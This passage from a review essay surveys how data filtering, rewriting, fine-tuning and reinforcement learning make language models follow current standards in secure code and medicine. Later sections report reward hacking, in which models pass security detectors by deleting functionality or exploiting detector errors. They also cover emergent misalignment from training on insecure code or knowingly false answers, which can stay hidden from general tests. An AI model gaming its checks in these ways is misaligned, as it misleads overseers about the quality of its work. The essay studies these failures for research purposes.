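Filters for code can have the same gap. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) lists syntax errors, poor readability and low modularity as reasons to remove code, but a program that uses MD5 can have none of these faults. As recently as May 2026, *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* suggested that developers could consider screening training code with static analysers.

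### Rewriting instead of removing

Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, compared filtering and rewriting on the same Python code. They first removed files that didn't compile, then those that scored below 7 out of 10 on pylint, a program that checks coding style. The pylint filter alone cut the collection by about a third. Llama 3.3 70B then rewrote the remaining files in two rounds, first to apply rules from Google's style guide, such as descriptive names and error handling, and then to make each program self-contained and replace slow algorithms.

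To measure the effect of each step, the researchers continued pre-training Llama 3.1 8B on 50 billion tokens, 16% of them code. Filtering raised the HumanEval score by one or two points, and the two rounds of rewriting added about 14. Rewriting took only 22% more computation than having the same large model score every program.

These gains are in whether the code works, and Fujii and colleagues acknowledge that insecure patterns may remain. The rewritten corpus may also reflect the rewriting model's own preferences. If that model doesn't identify MD5 as insecure, it will improve the variable names and leave MD5 in place. Rewriting also lowered scores on another benchmark, MBPP, by about ten points, because the trained model had learned tidier function names than the tests required. The researchers dropped that benchmark, which seems fair, but the same renaming could break code that other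 programs depend on.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful web pages instead of code. A classifier scored pages for harm from 0 to 5, and a model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained the danger or gave historical context. The researchers turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into essays on why the request was wrong. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on these mixtures and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

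After ordinary safety training, all the models almost always refused harmful requests. They differed after the researchers trained them a little more on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effect of safety training. The model trained on unaltered data then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Using rewritten pages reduced this to 33.6%, adding the refusals reduced it further to 25.1%, and adding the essays as well reduced it to 20.0%. Much of the benefit therefore came from new material that directly taught the desired behaviour. The equivalent for password storage would be many texts explaining why MD5 is unsuitable and what to use instead.

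### Asking for the good kind

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues used human preference scores as labels while pre-training models of roughly 100 million parameters. Maini and colleagues report that these models produced less toxic text than models fine-tuned after pre-training.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) report results in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* for two labelling methods that Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed in 2023. One attaches a numerical toxicity score to the text as metadata, and the other puts a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before the text. After training, prompts start with the label for harmless text. On ToxiGen, a test with prompts about minority groups, the labels reduced average toxicity from 41 to 22 and 19 on a scale of 100. Instructing a model trained without labels to be respectful reduced it only to 32. But on a second test, the models trained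 with labels scored 28 and 30, compared with 31 for the model trained without them.

Maini and colleagues scattered a special marker through harmful passages during pre-training. When the finished model writes, the software can check how likely the marker is to follow each possible continuation and drop the continuations where it is most likely. Models pre-trained with the markers complied with about 8% of harmful requests, again after the extra mathematics training, compared with about 30% when the markers appeared only in later fine-tuning. Apparently, a model has to learn to distinguish harmful text early for the distinction to last.

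The company that runs a model can add a label to every request, so labelling could change the model's defaults without users needing to know about it. However, these experiments all labelled toxic or harmful text, which is probably easier to detect than a dose from a superseded guideline. The model can also learn only the distinction that the labels make. If the detector passes code that hashes passwords with SHA-256, a request for "passed" code may well produce code that does the same.

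### Should bad examples stay in?

One objection to filtering is that a model must be trained on examples of bad practice to recognise it. A model trained on no examples of MD5, for instance, would be poor at security review. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering most kinds of questions.

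Li and colleagues tested the idea by adding posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, to the pre-training data of models with one billion parameters. The amount of clean text stayed constant, while 4chan's share of the total rose from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One of these, steering, shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The table gives toxicity on ToxiGen, where lower is better:

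| What the researchers did afterwards | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model with 4chan data was more toxic by default, but it was much easier to correct with steering and preference training and slightly easier to correct with fine-tuning on examples. Its internal activity also distinguished toxic from harmless text slightly better. However, strong steering made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

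A result from Maini and colleagues also supports this. When they trained a model only on pages with a harm score of 0, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. They think the model hadn't learned how to respond to harmful material because it had never seen any. But the safe pages were also a narrower selection, which could have weakened the model in other ways.

The two teams start from the same premise, that later training hides what a model learned in pre-training without erasing it, but they recommend different things. Maini and colleagues want developers to rewrite or mark harmful text before the model sees it. Li and colleagues argue that if the knowledge can't be erased, the model may as well learn a clear concept of toxicity that developers can then suppress. Improta and colleagues measured a fall in flawed code after later training on clean examples, which shows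 that such training can still change what a model does by default without a loss of correctness. But they didn't test whether their model, which had already seen ordinary public code, still recognised flaws.

The case for keeping examples of substandard practice unlabelled is weak. The 4chan experiment started from text with almost no toxicity, and with steering, the benefit peaked when about 10% of the data came from 4chan, then shrank. By contrast, if 70% of password programs use MD5, plenty of examples will remain even after a filter removes most of them. The added posts also made the model's output worse without steering, which matters most when users don't know what to ask for. Labels and written explanations let a model learn what bad practice looks like without presenting it as normal. A crude filter could remove these explanations too, since security lessons often include the insecure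 code they warn against.

### How far the results reach

Developers of large models filter their data. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz list Llama 3 among the models whose makers use quality classifiers. *Command A* (2025) describes removing known sources of sexual content and then applying a classifier for low-quality text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for duplicates, sexual content and personal data. These accounts show that filtering is feasible at scale, but the filters target harmful or poor text, not bad professional practice.

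The controlled comparisons, where researchers change the data and keep the rest of the training the same, all use models with at most eight billion parameters, and the models trained from scratch had at most 1.7 billion. Repeating these comparisons at the frontier would mean training a very expensive model twice. The gains may also be smaller there. Fujii and colleagues avoided starting from stronger models because these already did so well on code and mathematics that more data would have brought only marginal improvements. Better data might help more with security, since the strongest agents in Endor Labs' tests still left flaws in more than half of their working code.

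## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a standard

Post-training can make good practice the model's default even when the pre-training corpus is full of bad practice. It needs far fewer examples than pre-training, so developers can choose the examples carefully or check every program the model writes during training.

### What each method takes in

*SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a developer's request for a function that welcomes users by name when they log in. The simplest version joins the word "Welcome" to the username. If a username contains a script, the page will run it, a vulnerability called cross-site scripting. The secure version first escapes the name, so that a character such as `<` appears as text instead of starting a command.

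In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply the request together with the secure function. Training makes each piece of that function more probable, as in pre-training, but now somebody has chosen every example. The model still learns by imitation, so it will also copy any flaw the examples share.

Training on pairs uses both versions of the function. They have nearly all their text in common, and the comparison directs the training to the one part that differs, the call that escapes the name. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPGUARD*, do this with a small added network that reads the model's internal activity and gives each program a security score s between 0 and 1. Training then adds a penalty of

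max(0, Δ − (s_secure − s_insecure))

where Δ is the lead that the secure version should have. If Δ is 0.4 and the scores are 0.6 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.3. Two further terms train the model to write the secure version and keep it close to the original model, so that it doesn't forget how to program.

Reinforcement learning needs a request and a way to check responses, but no example answer. The model writes several responses, the check scores them, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. For example, if two of eight responses escape a user-supplied name in their code, those two become more likely. If none do, all eight get the same security score and the model learns nothing about escaping. Reinforcement learning therefore works best for practices that the model already uses occasionally.

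The check also has to try a hostile username, because tests with ordinary inputs pass both versions equally, as *DualGauge* (2025) points out.

### The first methods, retested

SVEN (2023) left the model unchanged and learned a short string of numbers that goes in front of the prompt and steers the model towards secure code. A second string steers it towards vulnerable code. SafeCoder (2024) fine-tuned the model on 465 security examples from 23 weakness classes, mixed with ordinary instructions.

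*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested SVEN and SafeCoder on a common set of Python tasks that came with runnable tests. CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, accepted 66.3% of SVEN's outputs and 64.8% of SafeCoder's, but only 5.8% and 3.0% passed the tests for both function and security. Many of the programs that CodeQL accepted didn't work at all.

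These rates make the training look worse than it was. The models were weak before it. A 2.7-billion-parameter model used with SVEN solved 14.0% of HumanEval's problems on the first try without SVEN and 11.7% with it. Tessa and colleagues also report 7.0% and 10.2% under a stricter rule, which required programs to pass the same tests and every analyser's checks. A stricter rule can't raise the pass rate, so at least one set of figures is wrong. The gap between CodeQL and the tests is large in both sets.

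The DeepGuard experiments applied the older methods to newer models. On Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the functional-and-secure rate was 69.6% without any security training, 70.5% with SVEN, 52.7% with SafeCoder and 80.8% with DeepGuard. The gain was smaller on a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters, where DeepGuard scored less than two points above the model without security training. DeepGuard also adjusts the model's output probabilities during generation, so its gains may not come entirely from training.

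*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* found that fine-tuning removed more of the weaknesses CodeQL detects than any of three prompting strategies did. But some repairs introduced new weaknesses, often in the input checks the model had just added.

### Teaching a model to look for flaws

A model can have learned about cross-site scripting and still fail to guard against it. When Wang and colleagues gave the welcome task to QwQ 32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, it produced the vulnerable version. When they told it to write secure code, it stripped the spaces around the username, which does not prevent cross-site scripting.

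Their method, SecPI, trains a model to search for weaknesses without a reminder:

1. A language model goes through a general collection of programming problems and picks those where a solution could have a security flaw. This gave 1,327 problems, all in Python.
2. A second model, DeepSeek R1, solves each problem under detailed instructions to list the weakness classes that might apply, draft the code and then revise it.
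3. The researchers delete the instructions and fine-tune the target model on what remains, which is the plain request, the reasoning and the code.

The whole process cost less than $100 for a model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers tested the trained models on CWEval, a set of 119 short tasks with security tests, and on BaxBench, which runs attacks against complete web servers. The share of QwQ 32B's solutions that were both functional and secure rose from 48.2% to 62.2% on CWEval and from 18.4% to 22.0% on BaxBench. Across four models, the average gain was 9.3 percentage points on CWEval and 2.3 on BaxBench.

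The share of working programs that were secure rose by about 23 points on both benchmarks. The share of all programs that were both working and secure rose less because many programs still didn't work, and the training may have broken a few more. On ordinary programming problems, the models' scores changed by between −6.8% and +2%.

SecPI seems mainly to train a model to do by default what it would otherwise need instructions to do. The trained model scored only 1.5 points higher on CWEval than the untrained model did with the detailed instructions in its prompt. This suggests that the method is limited, since a model can't learn to check routinely for a weakness that its earlier training didn't cover.

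What the model practises during training also matters. In one variant, the researchers told DeepSeek R1 exactly which weakness each problem was likely to lead to. An untrained model wrote its safest code when given this kind of hint, but training on the resulting solutions worked much worse. The reasoning in those solutions started from a known weakness, so the trained model never learned to look for one.

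Training on injection flaws alone also helped with memory-safety flaws, but the size of the effect is unclear. The paper gives the gain as 9.9 points in one place and 8.9 in another. The second figure goes with a functional-and-secure rate of 73.3%, which contradicts the reported finding that only 51.3% of working programs were secure.

### Rewarding code that a detector accepts

Imitation needs someone, or some model, to write the good examples. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replaced the examples with a learned judge. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to detect vulnerabilities, then used its verdicts as the reward for training other models. The method, SecCoderX, calculates

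reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

- Format is 1 if the answer marks its code properly and 0 otherwise.
- Security is 2 if the detector finds no flaw and 0 if it finds one.
- Length is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the model's original answer, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 beyond those limits.
- Similarity, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the program's structure matches the original answer.

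For the welcome function, with made-up similarity values, the rewards would be:

| Version | Security | Length | Similarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the name as it is | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Escapes the name | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Deletes most of the function | 2 | −2 | 0.2 | −3.8 |

The last row shows why the formula is so elaborate. An empty program has no vulnerabilities, so a reward for security alone would teach the model to write as little as possible. But the formula doesn't involve running the program. The length and similarity terms only keep the program close to what the model wrote before, including any mistakes.

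The detector also makes mistakes. On four sets of labelled code, it caught 81% of the flawed programs, and about 41% of its warnings were false, even though the researchers had specified which weakness class to look for.

Wu and colleagues measured an "effective safety rate", which counts each secure program by the share of its tests that it passes.

| Base model | CWEval, before | CWEval, after | Average of two benchmarks, before | Average, after |
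|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 19.0% | 18.1% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 30.4% | 34.3% | 28.4% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.9% | 34.3% | 32.5% | 35.8% |

The paper's headline improvement of about 10% is relative, and the averages rose by only 2.0 to 3.5 points. CWEval provides better evidence than the other benchmark, which relied on a language model to judge whether the code worked. On CWEval, one model got slightly worse and another gained the equivalent of less than two tasks. SecCoderX at least avoided the damage caused by SafeCoder, which lowered the largest model's average to 20.2% in the same comparison.

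### Passing the check without being secure

A static analyser can recognise a database query that includes raw input, but *SPLASH* (2026) notes that a missing safeguard, such as an omitted salt, often leaves no pattern to match. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs on one benchmark. A model trained to pass such a tool's checks can therefore still produce most of the same flaws.

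Optimising for security can also break the program. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) describes methods that improved security by deleting the vulnerable code, along with the functionality it provided. The most extreme case tested by Tessa and colleagues was PromSec, which rewrites the prompt until an analyser reports no problems. CodeQL found no problems in 98.5% of PromSec's programs, of which 60.0% didn't work and only 13.3% passed the tests.

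Sometimes the security reward has no effect. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) based 40% of the reward on the analyser Bandit in a small pilot with 20 programming puzzles per model. Bandit flagged nothing in any program, before or after reinforcement learning, so the security term never distinguished one answer from another. The best version passed at least one test on only one puzzle. Puzzles like these give an attacker little to exploit, and Bandit can find no security problems in a program that doesn't work.

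In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) base the reward on attacks that succeed. Their system, FALCON, has one model write short scripts that attack the code. For the welcome function, a script might pass in a username containing HTML and record what the function returns. FALCON discards scripts that fake the result, for example by replacing the function they are supposed to attack. It then applies fixed rules to determine whether the recorded behaviour shows a crash or an exploited weakness.

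During training, a program loses the security reward only when these rules confirm an attack. A program that no script breaks keeps the reward, even if better scripts would have broken it. Le and colleagues chose this approach because false alarms would punish correct code and push the model towards overcautious programs that do less.

They compared FALCON with two other rewards, an analyser-based one called REAL and a learned detector called SecCodePRM. Half of the total reward always came from ordinary functional tests. The table gives functional-and-secure rates on tests that played no part in the reward:

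| Security reward | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM and REAL | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model's training reward rose steadily, but with REAL or SecCodePRM alone, the smaller model's held-out rate eventually fell. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed this decline. Averaging REAL and SecCodePRM didn't help, but adding FALCON to either one did. Perhaps the analyser and the detector still provide a useful signal once a model can no longer raise its reward by exploiting their errors.

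SecCodePRM is still useful for choosing among finished programs. *SecCodePRM* (2026) reports that, on CWEval, using it to pick the best of 20 programs more often gave one that was both correct and secure than picking the program the code-generating model rated most probable. Choosing with a flawed scorer is less risky than training on its scores, because the candidates are programs the model would have written anyway. Training can move the model towards programs that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

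Tests on CWEval also provide direct evidence that attacks are easier to judge than code. GPT-5.2 was right 61% of the time when it judged whether a program was secure by reading the code, and 88% when it read a record of one attack. The first two stages of FALCON's fixed rules reached 97.5%, compared with 57% for CodeQL. However, the benchmark supplied the attacks, so the 97.5% measures how well FALCON recognises a successful attack, not how well it finds one.

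Even a real gain from training may be no larger than the gain from writing several programs and keeping the best. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, trained two Gemma 4 models with each of the three methods and compared them with the untrained models. In every case except the single attempt, the model wrote four programs and a ranking based partly on analyser findings chose one. These are the results for the larger model:

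| | Programs with a security issue, according to an analyser | Functional and secure, CWEval | Functional and secure, BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, single attempt | 44.8% | 49.5% | 33.0% |
| Untrained, best of four | 35.6% | 55.4% | 40.1% |
| Chosen examples, best of four | 32.1% | 53.7% | 36.7% |
| Preference pairs, best of four | 28.5% | 54.8% | 39.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four | 27.7% | 56.2% | 38.2% |

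Training clearly reduced analyser findings, but on the two benchmarks that run attacks, none of the trained models differed from the untrained model's best of four attempts by more than the margin of error. SecPI's larger gain on CWEval is consistent with this, because Wang and colleagues compared single attempts and taught the model to reason about weaknesses instead of training it on an analyser's findings. Kadam reviewed 628 earlier studies and found that only 70 had measured any aspect of quality besides the one they were trying to improve, which makes this kind of failure easy to miss.

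### Training on medical contrasts

Medicine has no equivalent of running an attack, so training towards a new guideline relies on good examples. In the cancer study by Huang and colleagues from August 2026, each example combined a current recommendation that the model rejected, the answer it preferred, and an explanation of the difference. The preferred answer could be any mistake the model treated as correct, not only a superseded guideline.

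The researchers presented the same 2,530 patient cases in four formats. The most effective was the extended matching question, in which several similar cases share one list of possible answers and the model has to match each case to the right one. They then tested Qwen3-4B on 1,992 cases that required it to determine a cancer's stage:

| Training format | Correct stage |
|---|---|
| No training | 57.6% |
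| Fill in the blank | 61.5% |
| Select all that apply | 61.7% |
| Short answer | 62.7% |
| Extended matching | 64.8% |

The trained model did about as well as GPT-5.4 without this training, which scored 65.1%. The trained model's reasoning also improved. It got both the stage and the explanation right in 59.6% of cases, up from 50.7%.

A second benchmark gives better evidence that the training replaced old advice. Its answers on lung cancer are largely out of date, and the model's agreement with them fell from 32.7% to 23.2% after training. On the current staging test for the same type of lung cancer, the model's accuracy rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. Someone who relied only on the older benchmark would have concluded that the training made the model worse.

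All four formats included the wrong alternatives and differed only in how they arranged them, so the study doesn't show that contrasts themselves help. Determining a cancer's stage is also a narrower skill than choosing a treatment.

### What the judges overlook

Raters reward only what they notice, so hiring more of them may not help. Extra raters cancel out scattered errors but reinforce shared ones, as low temperature does. Suppose raters compare the two welcome functions and each has a 30% chance of spotting the missing escape. If those who miss it choose at random, each rater prefers the secure version 65% of the time, and a majority of five prefers it 76% of the time. If those who miss it all prefer the shorter function, these figures fall to 30% and 16%.

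No experiment seems to have shown this directly for a professional standard by training one model on ordinary practitioners' preferences and another on experts'. Related evidence makes it plausible. Kadam cites a study by Singhal and colleagues in which preference training raised the reward largely by making answers longer, because the model that stood in for the raters favoured length. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent raters do more than add noise, since removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. However, these were ratings of harm, not of professional quality.

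Raters may also be confident when they are wrong. In a user study by Perry and colleagues, described by Kadam, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to think their code was secure.

One remedy is to have language models make the comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found them more reliable than human annotators on mathematics and coding questions, since annotators aren't experts in every kind of problem. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), most of the models tested almost always picked the more secure of two programs, and Mistral Large 2 did so 99.5% of the time. Models did much worse, at 60% to 67%, when Le and colleagues had them judge programs one at a time. Comparing two programs is probably easier than judging one, and the secure program shows what to look for in the flawed one.

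A model can also sometimes become more accurate than the answers it is fine-tuned on. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found this in 2023 when they fine-tuned GPT-4 on the answers of a much weaker model, and they called it weak-to-strong generalisation. It offers some hope that a model that has already learned the better practice could follow it despite its raters' mistakes. But they warned that a strong model may imitate human errors more easily than a weak model's errors, because it was trained on so much human writing.

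### Training on bad examples

In 2025, Betley and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, fine-tuning models to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for, without telling them it was insecure. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. The same kind of training didn't have this effect when the requests said that the insecure code was for a security class, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

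Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Knowingly Wrong* that the harm comes from training a model to say things it doesn't believe. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A slightly wrong answer might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. Training on the mildest mathematical errors led to misaligned answers on 4% of unrelated test questions, and training on the worst led to misaligned answers on more than 60%.

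Very wrong answers differ from slightly wrong ones in many ways besides how little the model believes them, so this result doesn't settle the cause. A second experiment is more convincing because it kept the false claim the same. For each of 12 facts from recent news, one set of training answers asserted a false version, and another described a consistent world in which that version was true. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Models were generally most misaligned when they stated the false version while their internal activity still marked the true one as true.

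Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite a study by Soligo and colleagues, which argues that training more easily makes a model bad in general than bad at one thing. They also cite several cases in which models became misaligned after learning to cheat on their rewards. A reward that a model can satisfy without writing secure code could therefore make the model misaligned as well as waste effort, at least if the model recognises that it is cheating.

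Ordinary substandard data seems much less dangerous than Betley's. A model trained on thousands of tutorials that use MD5 during pre-training has not yet learned anything firm that they would contradict, so it should learn the bad habit and little else. The risk is probably greater when a company fine-tunes a capable model on its own old code, because the model may already be able to identify many of the flaws. Nobody has shown that this happens. *Knowingly Wrong* didn't test code, and its results may not carry over, because a program with a missing check doesn't contain a false claim the way a wrong answer does.

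If it does happen, screening the data may not reveal it. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset. Mixing in good data may not fix it either. Dubiński and colleagues found that this can hide misalignment from general tests, while the misalignment persists on prompts that resemble the training data.

The same mechanism could affect correct updates. If a model has firmly learned last year's guideline, this year's conflicts with what it learned, as a false statement would. Training the model to recite the new recommendation might then do some of the same harm, though training text that explains what changed and why might avoid it. The cancer examples included such explanations, but the researchers tested only medical skills afterwards.

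## Instructions, reference documents and automatic checks

Developers can make a model follow a newer guideline without retraining it by putting the guideline in the prompt. Users can do the same or ask for secure code. How well this works depends on why the model fell short of the standard.

### What each aid adds

In the login page example, a general reminder to write secure code contains no new facts, but it can prompt the model to use information from its training, such as the need for a slow password hash.

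The model may also miss a precaution that the request doesn't imply, such as locking an account after repeated wrong guesses. A list of requirements can include such precautions.

Other gaps come from old information. A model that learned an outdated number of PBKDF2 rounds needs a document with the current figure, because asking it to be careful won't provide that figure.

A model with all this information can still make mistakes, but a tool can catch some of them by testing the finished page. For example, it might attempt a hundred logins in a row or calculate the contrast between the text and the background.

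### One sentence about security

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks, which are filling in a function, writing a whole file and rebuilding part of a project. The task descriptions cover only what the software should do. Hidden tests check that the code works and then attack it. Without a reminder about security, the best of six agents produced working and secure code for 25.1% of the 450 tasks.

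The researchers then added one sentence to every task and reran four of the agents. In that sentence, they asked for code that meets the functional requirements "while also being secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder | Change in working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
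| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

For three of the four models, this is a big improvement with almost no loss of working code. The sentence contained no information about how to prevent an attack, so these models must already have been able to write many of the defences. But even the best of them failed more than half of the tasks.

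With the reminder, these three models produced working and secure code for about half the tasks on memory errors, file paths and deserialisation (turning stored data back into program objects). They hardly improved at avoiding two other kinds of flaw, which were revealing information a program should withhold and fetching any web address a user supplies. Rashidi's programs often had the second flaw.

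Wu and colleagues conclude that the models still lack some security knowledge. Their breakdown by weakness also suggests another explanation. A model can infer from the code that an array needs a length check, but which addresses to refuse depends on a policy that neither the task nor a general reminder includes. These two kinds of flaw account for only 15 of the 150 vulnerabilities, so the evidence on them is limited.

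DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have had a different problem, which is that it couldn't write checks that worked, so asking for them wouldn't help much. Security experts read 20 of its failed attempts from the runs without a reminder and found gaps in basic defences, including code labelled as validation that didn't really validate.

Blain and Noiseux found a much smaller effect. They gave five models the same 50 requests a second time, adding instructions to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow. Their tool COBALT flagged 152 of the 250 programs (60.8%), down from 162 (64.8%). The flagged share fell by 12 percentage points for Mistral Large and eight for GPT-4o, while Llama 3.3 had one more flagged program than before.

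The models probably explain much of the difference. Blain and Noiseux tested older models that answered in one go. The agents in the newer study could read the project and run their code, and they used the highest reasoning effort available. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the same advantages and barely improved.

The detection methods also differ. The newer study counts a flaw when an attack works, whereas COBALT also flags memory allocations that are safe on an ordinary 64-bit computer. A model could reasonably leave those alone, which may partly explain why the results for memory allocation hardly changed even though the instructions named integer overflow. This can't be the full explanation, because the same models labelled most of these programs vulnerable when asked to review them. Asking a model to review finished code may work better than reminding it beforehand.

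### Naming the weakness

A more specific instruction names the flaw the agent should avoid. Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of this approach on the 186 SusVibes tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, whose normal prompt already contained a light security reminder. In one version, the agent first chose from a list the weakness classes it thought relevant. In the other, the researchers told it which class the task would test.

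| Instruction | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light reminder only | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent chooses likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

When the agent chose the weaknesses itself, it gained five secure features and lost 13 working ones. Some insecure solutions became secure, but some secure ones stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suggest the agent may have focused on security and neglected functional requirements.

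The agent also chose classes poorly. It picked about seven per task, though most tasks had only one correct class, and it still often missed that one. Its picks included about 67% of the correct classes when the solution was secure and 56% when the solution worked but was insecure. This fits the idea that recognising the risk helps, although easier tasks might make it easier both to recognise the risk and to write a secure solution.

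When the agent was told which weakness to look for, nearly three quarters of its working code was still insecure, so not knowing the weakness was only a small part of the problem on these tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet is an old model, though, and a newer one benefited more from the same kind of hint in the experiment on security requirements below.

### Rules for interface designers

Deceptive design is harder to prevent with instructions, because it may serve the purpose of the page. Chen and colleagues tried three new prompts on six of their shop components, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The shortest was an instruction to "avoid any deceptive or manipulative design patterns". A longer one listed six things not to do, such as hiding important information. The third gave 12 rules based on human values, including protecting users' economic interests and ensuring informed consent.

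Each model made 36 components with each prompt. The table shows how many contained a deceptive design:

| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No priorities | 22 | 17 | 54.2% |
| Usability principles | 19 | 22 | 56.9% |
| Avoid deception | 17 | 18 | 48.6% |
| List of things not to do | 16 | 17 | 45.8% |
| Human values | 11 | 17 | 38.9% |

The human-values prompt had the lowest rate of deceptive components, but the differences between the five prompts were not statistically significant (p = 0.21). All of its improvement over the prompt with no priorities came from Gemini, whose count halved. DeepSeek produced the same number of deceptive components with both prompts.

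The list of things not to do did only slightly better than the single sentence, even though it paraphrases the categories that the annotators used to judge the results. Every prompt still asked for a component that resembled a real shop, so the models had to reconcile that request with the new rules.

The annotators considered the models' explanations as well as their designs, so part of the decrease may come from changes in the explanations alone. A model that has just read 12 rules about human values might describe the same green button as calming instead of persuasive.

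### Requirements from a security manual

Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, tested whether models write more secure code when the security requirements are stated. Farinha connected the models to software that matches words in the task to topics in a manual of security requirements and returns the requirements for a medium-risk application. The software supplies no code examples and has no information about the benchmark's tests.

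Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 59 short Python programs, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 web applications from BaxBench. For the web applications, Farinha also used a prompt from BaxBench's developers that names the weaknesses to be tested.

| Result | Ordinary prompt | With requirements | With tested weaknesses named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs that passed all security tests | 26 of 59 | 46 of 59 | – |
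| Python programs that passed all functional tests | 25 of 59 | 20 of 59 | – |
| Python programs that passed both | 12 of 59 | 18 of 59 | – |
| Web applications that worked | 26 of 28 | 21 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Web applications that worked and were secure | 17 of 28 | 18 of 28 | 23 of 28 |

The requirements clearly made the Python programs pass more security tests. But the number of programs that were both secure and working did not rise significantly, and neither did the number of secure, working web applications. In two further runs with Opus 4.7 as an agent, the number of such web applications fell slightly, from 16 to 15 and from 18 to 16.

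Six web applications worked with the ordinary prompt but failed with the requirements added. Two failed because of programming errors, such as using a library that wasn't installed. The other four were stricter than the tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1" to register a user, which most people would consider a fault in the test.

Another application rejected login requests that contained a field the specification didn't mention. This is a sensible precaution on a new site, but on an existing one it could lock out customers whose app sends the extra field. So some of the lost functionality shouldn't be blamed on the benchmark.

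The prompt that named the weaknesses did better, producing 23 working and secure applications. This is a much larger gain than Zhao and colleagues found, perhaps because Opus 4.5 is a stronger model or because the applications are smaller than the projects in their study. BaxBench calls this prompt unrealistic because a real developer would have to predict every weakness an attacker might exploit.

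The manual also had gaps. In one task, an attacker could stall the application with text that took an extremely long time to search. None of the 41 requirements returned for that task covered this weakness, and the application failed the test. The program that the agent wrote after being told about the weakness passed. In most sessions, the software also returned so much text that the agent received it as a file and read only part of it.

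These are small experiments with one attempt per task. Farinha also wrote the manual, built the software and decided what had caused each failure. The published tests limit how much Farinha's involvement could affect the scores, but the explanations for the lost functionality need an independent check.

### Supplying the current guideline

For medical advice, the obvious document to give a model is the current clinical guideline. Zeng and colleagues collected 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines, such as a new dose, a different threshold for treatment or a wider group of eligible patients. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and asked for an updated recommendation. GPT-5 judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct and included every important part of the revision.

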